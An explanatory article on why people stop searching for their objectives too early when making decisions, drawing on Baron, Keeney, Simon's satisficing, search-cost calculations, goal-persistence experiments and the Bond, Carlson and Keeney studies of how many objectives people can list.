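# Stopping the search for goals too early: why people settle on oversimplified objectives and what it does to their decisions

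## What it means to search for goals, and to stop too soon

Premature cessation of goal search is a failing in decision making in which a person decides what a choice should achieve before thinking of everything that matters, and so chooses by an incomplete standard. For example, someone compares apartments on rent and distance from work, signs a year's lease, and thinks about noise only after the first night there. Their reasoning about rent and distance may have been faultless.

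The phrase "stopping the search for goals too early" describes the failing but is not an established term or the name of a research field. Existing work consists of a general theory of thinking that counts goals among the things people search for, a practical method for helping decision makers identify their objectives, and a small set of experiments on how well people list their own. Here, "goal" and "objective" both mean a standard by which a person judges the options in a decision, such as low cost or safety. Goal search is the effort to find out which standards are relevant to the decision, as distinct from the search for options or for facts about them. An omitted objective matters to the person but is missing from the list they used to choose.

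### Thinking as search and inference

The general theory comes from Jonathan Baron, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, whose textbook *Thinking and Deciding* (5th edition, 2024) describes all thinking as search followed by inference. People start to think when they are in doubt about what to do, believe or want. They then search for possibilities, which are candidate answers to the doubt; goals, which are the criteria for judging those answers; and evidence, which helps to show how far a possibility achieves a goal. In inference, they judge each possibility more or less favorably based on the evidence and the goals. Thinkers move back and forth between the searches in no fixed order.

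Baron is not quite happy with the word "goal" because it brings to mind soccer, where the ball either goes in or doesn't. Most goals in the theory are more like the scales judges use to score divers and gymnasts. An apartment, for example, can be more or less safe and more or less cheap.

One of Baron's examples is a college student with room for one elective course. At first the student's only goal is to find a course, which doesn't help in choosing because every course satisfies it. A friend recommends a class on the Soviet Union, and the student notices an interest in recent history. The student then asks about the work and hears that there is heavy reading and a twenty-page paper. This conflicts with another goal, having an easier term, which the student had all along but didn't notice until considering this course.

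In the apartment hunt, the possibilities are apartments, and the goals might include rent, distance from work or school, design and safety. Baron argues that the goals determine which evidence the searcher looks for. A searcher who has not considered safety has no reason to ask about the locks or the security of the building and neighbourhood. Once safety is a goal, the answers to those questions become evidence that can move one apartment above another. Goals also determine whether a fact counts for or against an option. Being big and heavy counts in a car's favour if the buyer cares about safety, and against it if the buyer cares about mileage.

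This makes a missing goal harder to notice than a missing fact. A searcher who wants to know the rent and can't find it knows what is missing, but one who hasn't thought of safety may look at a flimsy door and learn nothing from it. In *Generating Objectives*, the main experimental work on the subject, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) say complete lists matter for the same reason, because a decision maker who overlooks a key objective may ignore information that would have told the options apart.

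### Fundamental and means objectives

Good locks are what Baron calls a subgoal, because people want them for the sake of safety. Decision analysts, who help people and organisations make hard choices, make the same distinction. In their terms, a fundamental objective is something a person wants for its own sake within the decision at hand, while a means objective is something the person wants only because it helps to achieve another objective.

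Ralph Keeney, the decision analyst most closely associated with the distinction between means and fundamental objectives, illustrates it with an oil pipeline in *Value-Focused Thinking*, a column for oil and gas engineers. Following the authorised safety procedures is a means to sound construction, which is a means to fewer accidents in operation. Fewer accidents matter because they spare lives and the environment, and because they keep the pipeline running, which holds down repair costs and brings in revenue. Lives, environmental damage, costs and revenue are the fundamental objectives, and Keeney would have planners compare routes and designs on those alone. Scoring a design for sound construction and again for the lives it saves would count the same advantage twice.

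The same objective can be a means for one person and fundamental for another, even when both face the same decision. Bond and colleagues give the example of "increase my knowledge". For someone who enrols in a course solely to improve their chances of a raise, knowledge is a means to the fundamental objective "increase my salary", while for someone who enjoys knowing the subject, it is a fundamental objective. For this reason, the researchers did not classify the objectives in their experiments as means or fundamental, and examined only whether people could produce them.

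The usual way to test whether an objective is fundamental is to ask why it matters. If the answer names another objective, the first is at least partly a means to it. If the answer is that it simply matters, it is probably fundamental. Asking the question can also reveal objectives that people had missed. In *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking* (MIT Sloan Management Review), Keeney gives the example of air pollution standards. People who draft them have usually focused on parts per million of pollutants. If they asked those affected what they cared about, they would hear about health, visibility and jobs. A search can therefore stop too soon in depth as well as in breadth. The drafters may list many pollutants and still not have reached the reasons for regulating any of them.

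In a 1992 book, Keeney set out a method built on this idea and called it value-focused thinking. Keeney argues that most people facing a decision line up alternatives first and only afterwards ask what is good or bad about each. In value-focused thinking, the decision maker first works out the objectives, then uses them to invent and compare alternatives. Analysts still build on the method. For example, *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (2026) describes a procedure that begins with interviews about stakeholders' objectives and feeds the results into an optimisation model, which generates the options.

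Baron's student doesn't fit this advice well, because the student discovered the workload goal by looking at an option. But Keeney and Baron disagree less than this example suggests. Keeney accepts that going back and forth between values and alternatives is useful, and even recommends finding further values by imagining an alternative and asking what is wrong with it. Baron thinks the student framed the problem too narrowly. "What should I do with this opportunity?" would have been a better question than which course to take, since a student drawn to the foreign service might have done better with an independent study project than with any course on the list. Both object to letting the available options determine which goals people consider.

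### When a stop is premature

Most searches for goals leave something out, but that alone doesn't make stopping a mistake. Baron (1993), in *Why teach thinking?*, treats search as an action like any other, with drawbacks as well as benefits. Baron writes that "we can think too much", because more search gets in the way of the thinker's goals once its expected drawbacks exceed its expected benefits.

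A stop is therefore premature when one more round of search would have been worth the effort by the person's own standards. A round is any further attempt to find out what else matters, such as ten minutes with a pencil or a conversation with a previous tenant. Its expected benefit is roughly the chance that it turns up a missing objective, times the chance that the objective would change the choice, times how much better the changed choice would be.

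As an invented example, suppose that ten more minutes of thought give the apartment hunter a one in four chance of finding a missing objective, that such an objective would change the choice one time in five, and that the better apartment would be worth $1,000 more to the tenant over the lease. The expected gain is 1/4 × 1/5 × $1,000, or $50, which is more than most people earn in ten minutes. If the choice were about a sandwich, with $2 at stake, the same ten minutes would be worth ten cents. A short list of objectives is therefore not necessarily a mistake. Two may be enough for lunch, and also for an apartment if the available places don't differ in anything else the tenant cares about.

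The calculation has to use what the person could reasonably have expected at the time, because somebody may stop too soon and be lucky, or search sensibly and still miss the one thing that turns out to matter. The chance that something is missing is hard to estimate, because the searcher can't see the missing objective and feeling finished is an unreliable sign that the list is complete. Keeney tells readers that when they think their list is done, often within fifteen minutes, they "definitely are not done".

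Other analysts trust that feeling more, provided someone has tested it. Lawrence Phillips, in *A theory of requisite decision models* (1984), calls a decision model "requisite" when its form and content are sufficient to solve the problem. The people facing the problem build the model with an analyst, use their unease about its results to improve it, vary the inputs to see what changes, and stop when no new intuitions arise. Phillips gives an example in *Decision Analysis for Practitioners*, in which a company board was choosing between an old product and a new one and disagreed about some of the figures. The old product came out ahead only if three changes were made together, and no member believed all three. The board approved the new product at that meeting. Its open questions were about figures, not goals, but the same reasoning applies to a search for goals, which can stop when nothing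 people could plausibly still find would change their choice.

The phrase "by the person's own standards" is clear enough when the missing objective is one the person already holds and would acknowledge at once if reminded of it, as with the tenant, who always cared about sleep. But thinking can also lead people to adopt new goals, and then it is unclear whether the old standards or the new ones should decide if the extra thought was worth it. Baron noted in 1993 that there was no generally accepted normative model, meaning an agreed standard of correctness, for the choice of goals.

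### Never looking, simplifying on purpose, and sticking to a goal

Stopping early is easy to confuse with three other things that can leave a person acting on too few goals.

Sometimes people don't search for goals at all. Baron calls this purposelessness, which means applying a rule without asking what it is for. The psychologist Max Wertheimer found that students who had learned to calculate the area of a parallelogram as base times height went on to use the formula on figures where it does not work. They had not understood that it works for a parallelogram because moving a triangle from one end to the other makes a rectangle. Baron sees the same pattern in people who want to punish a harm even when punishment would deter nobody. An apartment hunter who takes the cheapest place because "you always take the cheapest" never started searching for goals, so advice to keep searching would not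 address the problem.

Someone who simplifies on purpose can end up with the same short list of goals as someone who stopped searching early, and an outsider can't tell from the list which happened. The difference is whether the person considered the missing objective and left it out for a reason. *Omitted technical measures* (Eaton, Campo and colleagues, 2026) discusses how engineers choose the measures they use to compare large systems such as lunar landers, and gives practical concerns, simplicity, bias and oversight as reasons why a measure may be absent. Omissions for the first two reasons can be deliberate. Tracking a measure costs money, and one piece of guidance the paper cites advises engineers to search fully before pruning, by listing as many measures as possible and reserving the right to drop the less important ones later. Decision analysts ask for something similar when they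 want a set of goals to be both complete and concise. *Identifying fundamental goals of childbirth care for women with higher body weight*, a Swiss study, aimed for such a set when it condensed what mothers and professionals had said. Even when engineers simplify deliberately, though, it can be hard for them to know what they are leaving out, because, as Eaton and colleagues point out, they often don't know what a complete set would contain.

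Sticking to a chosen goal happens after the search. Holton, Grohn and colleagues (2024), in *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*, had 30 people fill fishing nets on a screen with octopus, crab or fish. A net could hold only one kind and earned a reward only when full, and switching kinds meant emptying it. Participants stuck with their current catch too long compared with a model that approximated the best possible play, especially when the net was fuller. As it filled, they also lost sensitivity to attractive alternatives faster than to bad news about their current catch. Fear of losing the catch does not seem to fully explain this persistence. Aenugu and O'Doherty (2025), in *Building momentum*, ran a token-collecting game in which players could switch and keep their progress. Players still favoured the set they had advanced furthest, more than they would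 have under a forward-looking strategy. Some of that persistence is sensible, since a nearly complete set may be the quickest route to a reward.

Neither game tests goal search, though, because the experimenters showed every available goal on the screen, so nobody could fail to think of one. "Goal" in these studies also means a target to reach, which is closer to a goal in Baron's soccer example than to the diving scores.

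The psychologists Arie Kruglanski and Donna Webster make the same distinction for beliefs in *Motivated closing of the mind* (1996). They describe a need for closure, a desire for definite knowledge on some question, and separate the urge to reach an answer as soon as possible ("seizing") from the urge to keep it ("freezing"). Stopping a goal search early resembles seizing, and clinging to a chosen goal resembles freezing. But their theory is about knowledge, and whether it also holds for goals is a separate question.

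Much of the evidence on this subject is by analogy, and there is far more of it than direct evidence. When Bond and colleagues published in 2008, they knew of no earlier study of whether people can generate the objectives that matter to them in a decision. They argued from related findings, which showed that people consider too few alternatives, too narrow a range of outcomes and too few explanations for an event. Sixteen years later, the passage headed "People have trouble generating relevant values" in Baron's fifth edition takes up about a page. Baron's framework helps readers judge how close each analogy is. In medical diagnosis, for instance, the doctor's goal of finding out what is wrong stays fixed. A doctor who settles on an answer too early has cut short a search for possibilities or evidence, so any lesson about goals has to be drawn by analogy.

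## When it makes sense to stop looking

Searching takes time, and a person who stops at something good enough often does better than one who holds out for the best. The social scientist Herbert Simon gave the best-known explanation. His argument mostly concerned the search for options, such as buyers for a house or moves in chess, so applying it to goals is reasoning by analogy.

### Satisficing

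Economists in the 1950s usually assumed that a rational person knows all the available options, can work out what each would lead to, and can rank every outcome against every other. Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), objected that there was no evidence that people do, or could do, these calculations in choices of any complexity. Simon proposed a simpler process, in which a person divides outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, looks at options one at a time, and takes the first satisfactory one. Simon later called this satisficing. The dividing line is the person's aspiration level, an idea Simon took from Kurt Lewin and other psychologists.

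In one of Simon's examples, someone selling a house regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Treating all prices above that as equally acceptable ignores the fact that $25,000 is better than $16,000. Simon's first answer to this objection was that the seller may never get to compare the two. Offers often arrive one after another, and the seller may have to accept or refuse $16,000 before knowing whether anyone will offer more.

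Looking for something good enough can also save an enormous amount of work. Simon tried it on two chess positions from the middle of a game. The next sixteen moves, eight by each player, could go in about 10²⁴ different ways. By looking for a clearly winning line instead of the best one, Simon needed to examine fewer than 100.

A fixed threshold might be so high that no option meets it or so low that every option does. In Simon's account, the threshold, or aspiration level, rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. A seller who gets three good offers in the first week starts to expect more, and one who hears nothing for a month becomes willing to accept less. Some people respond to failure by widening their search instead, which Simon considered the mark of a more persistent searcher. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business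 Organizations*, Simon (1978) added that adjusting thresholds this way might in the long run lead to the same choices as a full calculation that included the cost of searching, without requiring anyone to do that calculation.

Simon's 1955 paper was about the person choosing, and his 1956 sequel was about the surroundings in which people choose. Miłkowski (2016), in *Models of Environment*, counts the structure of the environment among the most important factors in Simon's theory. How well a stopping rule works depends on the options available. Someone who takes the first acceptable offer loses little if all the offers are much alike, but can lose a lot if they vary widely.

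Stopping also frees people to do other things. In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, Simon (1967) argued that a mind with many needs, working on one thing at a time, must have a way to end work on each goal so that none of them takes over. It must also let urgent needs interrupt, through a mechanism that Simon thought had the properties usually ascribed to emotion. Someone who spends their evenings looking for the perfect apartment, and is still looking in the eighth month, has less time for other goals.

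### Several goals with no common measure

Simon also considered people with several goals that they can't convert into one another. Someone comparing two jobs might care about salary, climate, pleasant work and prestige. The standard theory requires a single overall score for each job, so the person must decide how much salary would make up for a bad winter. Simon instead proposed setting an aspiration level for each goal and calling an option satisfactory if it meets all of them. A job with a superb salary and an intolerable climate then fails, and the person doesn't have to put a dollar value on climate.

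Under this rule, if several options would pass, the person takes the first one they come to, and if none would, they lower a threshold or look for more options. The economist Reinhard Selten later developed a similar approach. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* explains, Selten's decision makers have goals they can't combine into one ranking, and they raise or lower the aspiration level for each depending on what is feasible. Engineers do something comparable when they train a machine-learning classifier to be as accurate as possible while keeping its false alarms and running time within set limits.

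It is easier to keep a goal on the list when a person can set a minimum standard for it instead of weighing it against other goals. Someone who has to weigh noise against rent may be tempted to leave noise out because the two are hard to compare, but it is much easier to decide that a bedroom facing a motorway is unacceptable. Difficult trade-offs are therefore a weaker reason for using a short list than they seem.

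In his Nobel lecture, Simon described two ways to satisfice. A decision maker can find the best solution to a simplified problem or a satisfactory solution to a more realistic one, and neither approach is better in general. Leaving out goals is one way to simplify. For example, an apartment hunter could look for the best combination of rent and distance, or for a place that is acceptable on rent, distance, noise and safety.

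Simon's 1955 model takes goals as given, but the lecture describes a case that raises the question of where they come from. In 1934 and 1935 Simon studied Milwaukee's playgrounds, which the school board and the city's public works department ran together. The heads of the two agencies seemed to agree on the programme's objectives, yet they constantly disagreed about how to divide spending between maintenance and supervising play. The public works administrator saw a playground as a green space in a crowded grey city, while the recreation administrator saw it as a place where children could play together with adult help. Simon concluded that when people can't connect a broad goal to particular actions, they judge their decisions by narrower goals that they can connect, and that which goals they choose depends on their knowledge, experience and position. Each administrator had a workable goal,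 but may not have considered what else playgrounds were for before settling on it.

### What another round of search is worth

If people knew the odds, they could calculate the right aspiration level. The appendix to Simon's 1955 paper does this for a house seller. The lowest price to accept today is the price the seller can expect to get by refusing today's offers and responding sensibly to later ones.

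Suppose a seller gets one offer a day, equally likely to be anything from $10,000 to $20,000, and must sell by the third day. On the third day the seller takes whatever comes, which is $15,000 on average, so on the second day any offer above $15,000 is worth taking. Half the offers will be above that, and they average $17,500. The other half of the time the seller waits and gets $15,000 on average, so the expected price at the start of the second day is $16,250. That is the lowest price the seller should accept on the first day.

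If the seller has no deadline but each new offer costs $200 in advertising and lost time, the right threshold is $18,000. One offer in five beats it, by $1,000 on average, so the expected improvement from waiting for another offer is exactly the $200 it costs. The economist George Stigler based an influential 1961 paper on search on this balance between cost and return, using the purchase of a second-hand car as his example. In general, according to Radner's *Satisficing*, if the searcher knows the odds, the finds are independent of one another and each look costs the same, the best possible rule is to satisfice, which means setting the right aspiration level and stopping at the first find that reaches it.

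It makes sense to keep searching for goals while the expected gain from another round is greater than its cost. Suppose that ten more minutes of thinking about objectives would cost someone $10, with a 5% chance of finding an objective that reverses their choice. If a reversal would be worth $2,000 to them, the expected gain is 0.05 × $2,000 = $100, so they should continue. They should stop when the chance falls below $10 ÷ $2,000, or 0.5%.

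Later rounds are usually worth less. If the chance of a reversal halves with each round, the second, third and fourth rounds are worth $50, $25 and $12.50, and the fifth is worth $6.25, so the person should stop after forty minutes.

The gain from another round of searching has to include anything the round makes possible later. Ten minutes that produce no new objective may still produce the idea of ringing the previous tenant, who knows about the noise. Someone who counts only what the next ten minutes will turn up directly can stop too soon. Radner notes that even in fairly simple search problems, the best policy sometimes can't be expressed as an aspiration level.

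Working out when to stop also takes effort. The statistician Leonard Savage pointed out that, under the standard theory, a person betting on a remote digit of π ought to calculate the digit, even if the calculation costs more than the prize is worth. He wondered whether the theory could account for the effort of thinking, but suspected that trying to do so would lead to a paradox. Radner describes a similar problem, in which people can search for a better way of searching, and then for a better way of doing that, but at some level have to act without having optimised. Simon's objection was more practical, that people generally don't know what further search will require or bring.

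The break-even figure is still useful, because the person in the example doesn't need to know whether the chance of a reversal is 3% or 8%, only whether it is above one in 200. For a large decision that they have thought about for five minutes, it very likely is. With $20 at stake, the chance would have to be above 50%, and it almost certainly isn't.

### How ambitious a searcher should be

*Optimal ambition in business, politics and life* (Landgren, Langendorf and Burgess, 2026) uses a model to give a more exact answer to how high an aspiration level should be. In the model, an agent has a fixed number of periods to try out strategies, which could stand for jobs, business ideas or fishing grounds. The agent knows the statistical distribution of rewards but not the reward from any particular strategy before trying it. In each period, the agent collects the current strategy's reward. If that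 reward reaches the agent's threshold, the agent keeps the strategy for all the remaining periods. Otherwise, the agent tries another. The aim is to collect the largest total reward.

An agent earns only the average reward if it is satisfied with anything and keeps its first strategy, or if it is never satisfied and keeps switching. Landgren and colleagues prove that the best threshold for keeping a strategy is finite but above the average reward. With only two periods left, for instance, an agent that switches after the first can expect the average reward in the second, so it makes no sense to keep a strategy that earned less than that. The best threshold rises when there is more time, because the agent can then use a good strategy for longer.

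For 100 periods and rewards that follow a bell curve, the best threshold is about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean. About one strategy in eighteen is that good, so the search typically takes less than a fifth of the time, and the reward over all 100 periods averages about 1.65 standard deviations above the mean. By the model's formula, setting the threshold 1.4 standard deviations too high lowers that average much more than setting it 1.4 too low. The average falls to about 0.9 when the threshold is too low and to about 0.2 when it is too high, because nearly nine times in ten the 100 periods run out before anything meets the higher threshold.

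Too much ambition hurts an agent more than too little, and a penalty for each period of search widens the difference. If the penalty is high enough, an overambitious agent does worse than one who never searched, and in the extreme case it is best not to search at all. Agents also do badly if they judge what is available only from peers who are doing better than they are, because many of them are then never satisfied.

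Landgren and colleagues compare the model with data on online dating and college applications. People most often wrote to partners slightly more desirable than themselves, and applications clustered around colleges where the applicant's test score was typical. These patterns fit moderate ambition but hardly test it, since students apply to several colleges at once and many are limited by money and distance. Landgren and colleagues also calculate the best threshold from known odds, whereas Simon's searcher arrives at one by trial and error.

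### Why a search for goals is different

Someone who refuses to choose until they are certain their list of goals is complete will never choose, and a few criteria are sometimes enough to choose well.

It is hard to know when to stop looking for objectives. Someone searching for options can judge each one by the goals they already have. The house seller, for example, keeps waiting after an offer of $17,000 because it is below the $18,000 threshold. Someone who has listed two objectives has no such comparison to make, because nothing about the list shows that a third is missing.

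How well the options do on the known goals can mislead people about whether their list of goals is complete. Suppose any apartment has an even chance of meeting a hunter's standard on each goal, independently of the others. One apartment in four will then satisfy a hunter with two goals, but only one in 32 will satisfy a hunter with five. The first hunter needs about four viewings to find a satisfactory place and may conclude that the search is going well. According to Simon, easy success raises aspiration levels, but it raises them for the goals the hunter already has. The hunter starts to insist on a lower rent and still doesn't ask about noise. This is a deduction from Simon's rules, not an observed pattern, but it suggests that satisficing has no built-in way to correct a list that is too short.

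The odds are also harder to know. The agents in the optimal-ambition model know the distribution of rewards from the start, and a house seller who doesn't know what offers to expect can learn about the market from each one. Someone who spends ten minutes looking for another objective and finds none learns much less, because the list may be complete or they may have been thinking along the wrong lines. The 5% in the example above would have to come from outside the search, perhaps from experience of how often such lists have been incomplete.

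A new goal also changes the measure of success. Finding another apartment doesn't change the earlier ones, but discovering that noise matters can change the ranking of every apartment the hunter has seen. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, point out that theories of learning and decision making often take goals as given, and that experimenters usually tell participants what to aim for. Yet goals determine what counts as a reward. A skier trying to win a race and a skier trying to find some friends on the same slope will be pleased by different things. Molinaro and Collins suggest studying the choice of goals like any other choice, by asking what value people attach to each goal and how they learn it. They admit that the theory "can become somewhat circular", because goals help determine what people value.

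The stopping rule has the same difficulty. The $2,000 in the example is the value of changing the choice as judged by the longer list of objectives, which the person doesn't have until the search has succeeded. Simon touched on this in 1955 when he remarked that an organism doesn't know how well it likes cheese until it has eaten some. When a choice can be undone without much trouble, trying it may be the easiest way to find out which objectives were missing. For example, a tenant who discovers that noise matters can leave a month-to-month tenancy at less expense than a three-year lease.

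The warning against too much ambition also applies less strongly to the search for goals. In the model of Landgren and colleagues, every period a person spends searching is one they could have spent enjoying a good reward. Listing objectives rarely takes that much time. Half an hour is about 1/17,500 of a year's lease, so doubling the time spent on the list loses almost nothing unless someone else takes the apartment in the meantime. Landgren and colleagues also cite earlier work by Meir Kohn and Steven Shavell, who showed that not knowing what is out there can be a reason to search longer, because people find out by searching. Most people who are trying to work out what they want are in that position.

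### Sticking to a goal once it is chosen

Another defence of settling early is that people gain by sticking with the goals they have, where a goal is again a target to reach, such as having lasagne for dinner. In laboratory tasks people often stick with a goal for too long, like the players who were reluctant to empty their fishing nets. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly argue in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* that persistence that looks irrational within one task can be sensible in ordinary life.

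One reason to stop looking is that a settled goal saves effort. A cook who decides on lasagne in the morning can ignore every other recipe in the shop and ask a housemate to pick up the pasta. A settled goal also protects people from temptation. Preferences often reverse when a smaller reward is close, so someone who sensibly planned to cook may want a takeaway when they walk past the restaurant, and is better off not reconsidering the plan there.

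The remaining reason to stop looking is that a concrete target gives people something to work towards, whereas values such as health and friendship are too abstract to guide every step. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick observed that people may take up a sport for the exercise or the company, but once a game is under way they want to win. Holton and colleagues acknowledge the risk that people will keep pursuing a target after it stops serving the values that led them to adopt it.

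Persistence can also be a good strategy when it is hard to calculate the right moment to quit. In *Make-or-Break*, Analytis, Wu and Gelastopoulos (2019) modelled people dividing their time between an all-or-nothing project, such as a grant application, and safe work that pays by results. Ideally, a person would give up on the project once progress fell below a certain threshold, but the threshold is too complicated for people to compute. A simpler, stubborn strategy is to decide at the outset whether the project is worth starting and then never give up. In the model, this almost always did better than a short-sighted strategy, in which people quit too early because they ignore the chance to reconsider later with better information.

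All these benefits begin after a person has chosen a goal, and most of them are the same whether the goal is good or bad. A cook who has forgotten that a guest can't eat dairy saves just as much effort by ignoring the other recipes. Holton and colleagues leave a full discussion of how people select goals out of their review, but they do say it is critical to learn to select goals that deserve the commitment, because goals are so stable once chosen. The stopping rule leads to the same conclusion, because a longer search is worth more when people will keep the goals they choose. They may lose a year to a missing objective if they keep their goals that long, compared with a week if they reconsidered them weekly.

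One of their arguments applies to the original choice. Nobody can plan out every possible goal in detail, so it may be efficient to pick one by a simple rule of thumb and save the careful planning for carrying it out. Holton and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants did roughly this, choosing goals by what had paid off before and then planning flexibly how to reach them. This is a good reason to choose quickly among the goals a person already has in mind, but not to assume that those are the only ones that matter. A cook who picks the usual recipe out of habit is especially likely to forget to consider the guest.

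Commitment may also make a missing objective harder to discover later. In the fishing-net experiment, the people who stuck most firmly to their goal were the worst at reporting what they had seen of the alternatives. If the same is true of objectives, a tenant who has settled on the cheapest apartment will be less likely to notice the motorway on a second visit than on the first.

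## How many of their own objectives people can list

In 2008, Bond and colleagues measured how incomplete people's lists of objectives are. In three studies with business students, participants left out slightly more than half of the objectives they later called relevant. Until then, researchers had generally assumed that people who know enough about a decision can list what they want from it.

### The procedure

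All three studies followed the same steps. Participants read a short description of a decision that mattered to them, such as choosing a business school, and wrote down every objective they considered relevant. The researchers then showed them a prepared master list of about thirty objectives that might bear on the decision, and participants ticked the ones relevant to them.

Participants then compared the two lists and marked every match between an objective they had written and one they had ticked. One written objective could match several ticked ones, so a broad objective could get credit for several narrower items. Ticked objectives counted as self-generated if they had a match and as recognised if they didn't. Finally, participants ranked or rated the importance of the objectives they had ticked.

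Suppose a student writes "near my family" and then ticks "geographic location" and "availability of electives". The student would match "geographic location" to "near my family", so it would count as self-generated. "Availability of electives" would count as recognised because it matches nothing the student wrote.

### What the three studies found

In Study 1, 84 full-time MBA students from eight universities on the US East Coast spent about 15 minutes filling in paper forms at a charity event, in return for a $5 donation each. They had already chosen a business school, but the researchers asked them to imagine that they had not. Of the 62 students who completed the forms correctly, 71% left out at least one of the five objectives they later ranked highest when listing their objectives, and 10% left out the one they ranked first.

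These students ranked their objectives immediately after seeing which ones they had missed. They might have overrated their own ideas to look competent, or overrated the ones they had missed because they guessed what the researchers were looking for. Study 2, a class exercise for executive MBA students, therefore delayed the ranking. Participants circled their ten most important objectives in class, and about a week later the researchers emailed them those ten to rank. By then, the students should have been less sure which ones they had thought of themselves. Even so, 79% had missed at least one of their top five objectives, and 35% had missed their most important one.

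Study 3 tested an idea from a letter Benjamin Franklin wrote in 1772, that difficult decisions are difficult chiefly because the reasons for and against are not all present to the mind at once. If so, thinking about the decision on several occasions should help. The researchers recruited first-year MBA students who were looking for a summer internship and had not yet chosen one. They asked the students to think about their objectives several times over a week, encouraged them to consult other people, and sent a reminder about three days in. The 28 students who finished still missed more than half of their objectives.

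| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | MBA programme, already chosen | MBA programme, already chosen | Internship, not yet chosen |
| Usable participants | 62 | 70 | 28 |
| Objectives on the master list | 28 | 31 | 29 |
| Ticked as relevant (average) | 13.6 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| Self-generated (average) | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Recognised (average) | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| Share of ticked objectives missed | 56% | 54% | 53% |

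Students recognised reliably more objectives than they generated themselves only in Study 1. The difference in the other two studies could easily be due to chance, so it is safer to conclude that students missed about half of their objectives than that they missed most of them.

### How much the missing objectives mattered

Leaving out objectives matters little if they are trivial, but students in Study 3 considered the ones they had missed almost as important as the ones they had listed. They rated the importance of every objective they had ticked on a scale from 1 to 9. Self-generated objectives averaged 7.4 and recognised ones 6.8, a reliable but small difference.

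The researchers included two extra objectives to check that the students were not giving everything a high rating. One was bogus, "allows me to mentor other employees", which no student had mentioned and was not on the master list. It averaged 2.9. The other, "helps me improve my communication skills", was a reasonable objective that only five students had ticked, and it served as a baseline. It averaged 4.7, about two points below the recognised objectives. The students evidently took the ratings seriously, but because the bogus objective appeared only at the rating stage, the study can't show how many would have ticked it on the master list.

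Bond and colleagues describe the omitted objectives as almost as important as the others, but the gap in their data looks somewhat larger. In Study 1, omitted objectives made up 56% of everything students ticked, so they would have filled about 2.8 of the top five places if importance had nothing to do with what came to mind. They actually filled 1.4, so people tend to think of the important objectives first, but not reliably. The 71% figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because someone with a 28% chance of missing each of five objectives will miss at least one about 80% of the time.

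In Study 2, recognised objectives in the top ten had an average rank of 5.8, against 5.1 for self-generated ones (1 is the most important). About half of the recognised objectives didn't make the top ten, so this comparison leaves them out. Recognised objectives filled 3.8 of the ten places on average, so if students had ranked their ten at random, a recognised objective would have come first about 38% of the time. The actual figure was 35%. That could mean the recognised objectives were as important as the rest of the top ten, but students may also have ranked them carelessly when the email arrived, which would give much the same result.

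### Recall, recognition and cheap ticks

One objection is that recognition is easier than recall, so a gap between what people write down and what they tick on a list would appear on almost any subject. People asked to name everyone in their class at school will run out of names, then recognise many more faces in the class photograph.

People making a decision don't usually have a master list of their objectives, so they have to rely on what they can recall. But the options can also remind them of objectives, as when Baron's student heard about a twenty-page paper and discovered a preference for an easier term. An applicant who never wrote down "geographic location" will probably still notice that a campus is three hours from the nearest airport. The studies measured what people could list before looking at any options, which may be less than what they would have in mind when they chose.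 Bond and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that the omissions lead to worse decisions.

A more awkward problem is that the experimenters wrote the master lists. Students ticked about half of the items in every study. If they had also ticked half of a list of sixty, they would have appeared far more forgetful. The finding that people miss about half of their objectives therefore depends partly on how long the lists were.

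The number of omissions also depends on how finely the lists divided objectives. The internship list included "enhances my resume", "improves my attractiveness for full-time job offers" and "could lead to a full-time offer from that firm". A student who had written "get a job out of it" might match that to one of these and tick the other two as well, which would count as two omissions. Some of the missing objectives may also have been means to objectives the student had listed, since a better résumé is mostly useful for getting a job. The researchers chose not to separate means from fundamental objectives, so we can't tell from the totals how often this happened.

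The master lists were incomplete too. In Study 1, students wrote down an average of 1.8 objectives that were not on the master list, and the researchers left these out of the count. Including them raises the average number of objectives that students came up with themselves to 7.8 and lowers the share they missed from 56% to 49%. The researchers added the most common of these objectives, such as school ranking and alumni support, to the list for Study 2.

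Generous matching had the opposite effect. One student matched "has a multicultural and multidisciplinary group of coworkers" to "provides opportunities to interact with senior managers", and another matched an enjoyable environment to good networking contacts. Bond and colleagues accepted every match students made. They believe that removing even the most doubtful matches would have made the lists look less complete, though they don't report by how much.

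Ticking a box takes little effort, so some students may also have ticked extra objectives to seem thorough. The researchers think this unlikely because participants were anonymous and would have had little reason to give high ratings to objectives they had ticked for show. But the anonymity can't have been complete in Studies 2 and 3, where students emailed their rankings or ratings. Students can also give "allows me to meet interesting people" a 7 without giving up anything. Asking how much pay they would sacrifice to meet interesting people would better show how much that objective matters to them.

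The students may have listed few objectives because they didn't try very hard. Bond and colleagues argue that, in that case, those who listed the fewest should have recognised the most new ones. In Study 1, the correlation between the number listed and the number of new ones recognised was instead slightly positive (0.18, not statistically significant). This is weak evidence against low effort, because people also differ in how many things they care about. Those who care about more things will both list and recognise more, which could hide the effect of low effort. Study 3 is more convincing, since the students had a week and were thinking about their own summer internships. But no comparison group listed its internship objectives in one sitting, so it is unclear how much the extra time helped.

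The three samples total 160 people, all business students, not counting 59 others who dropped out or left forms incomplete. The same paper reports a similar shortfall among executives at a software company, but another team provides the best evidence that the result isn't limited to business students.

### A test on Swiss wastewater planning

Haag, Zürcher and Lienert (2019), in *Enhancing the elicitation of diverse decision objectives for public planning*, surveyed 71 people online who were involved in five real decisions about regional wastewater infrastructure in Switzerland. Participants first listed the objectives they thought important, naming 3.3 on average. When the researchers gave them a master list, the average rose to 12, and the number of categories covered rose from 2.9 to 5.3. Participants consistently found that they had missed objectives they considered important.

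This gap is larger than the one among students, as the unaided lists were only about a quarter as long as the aided ones. One possible reason is that wastewater planning is a public decision. Students choosing an internship list what they want for themselves, while a resident can readily agree that a sewage plan should recover phosphorus without ever having personally wanted it to. Some of the objectives residents added from the master list may therefore reflect what they think a good plan should cover more than something they wanted but forgot to list.

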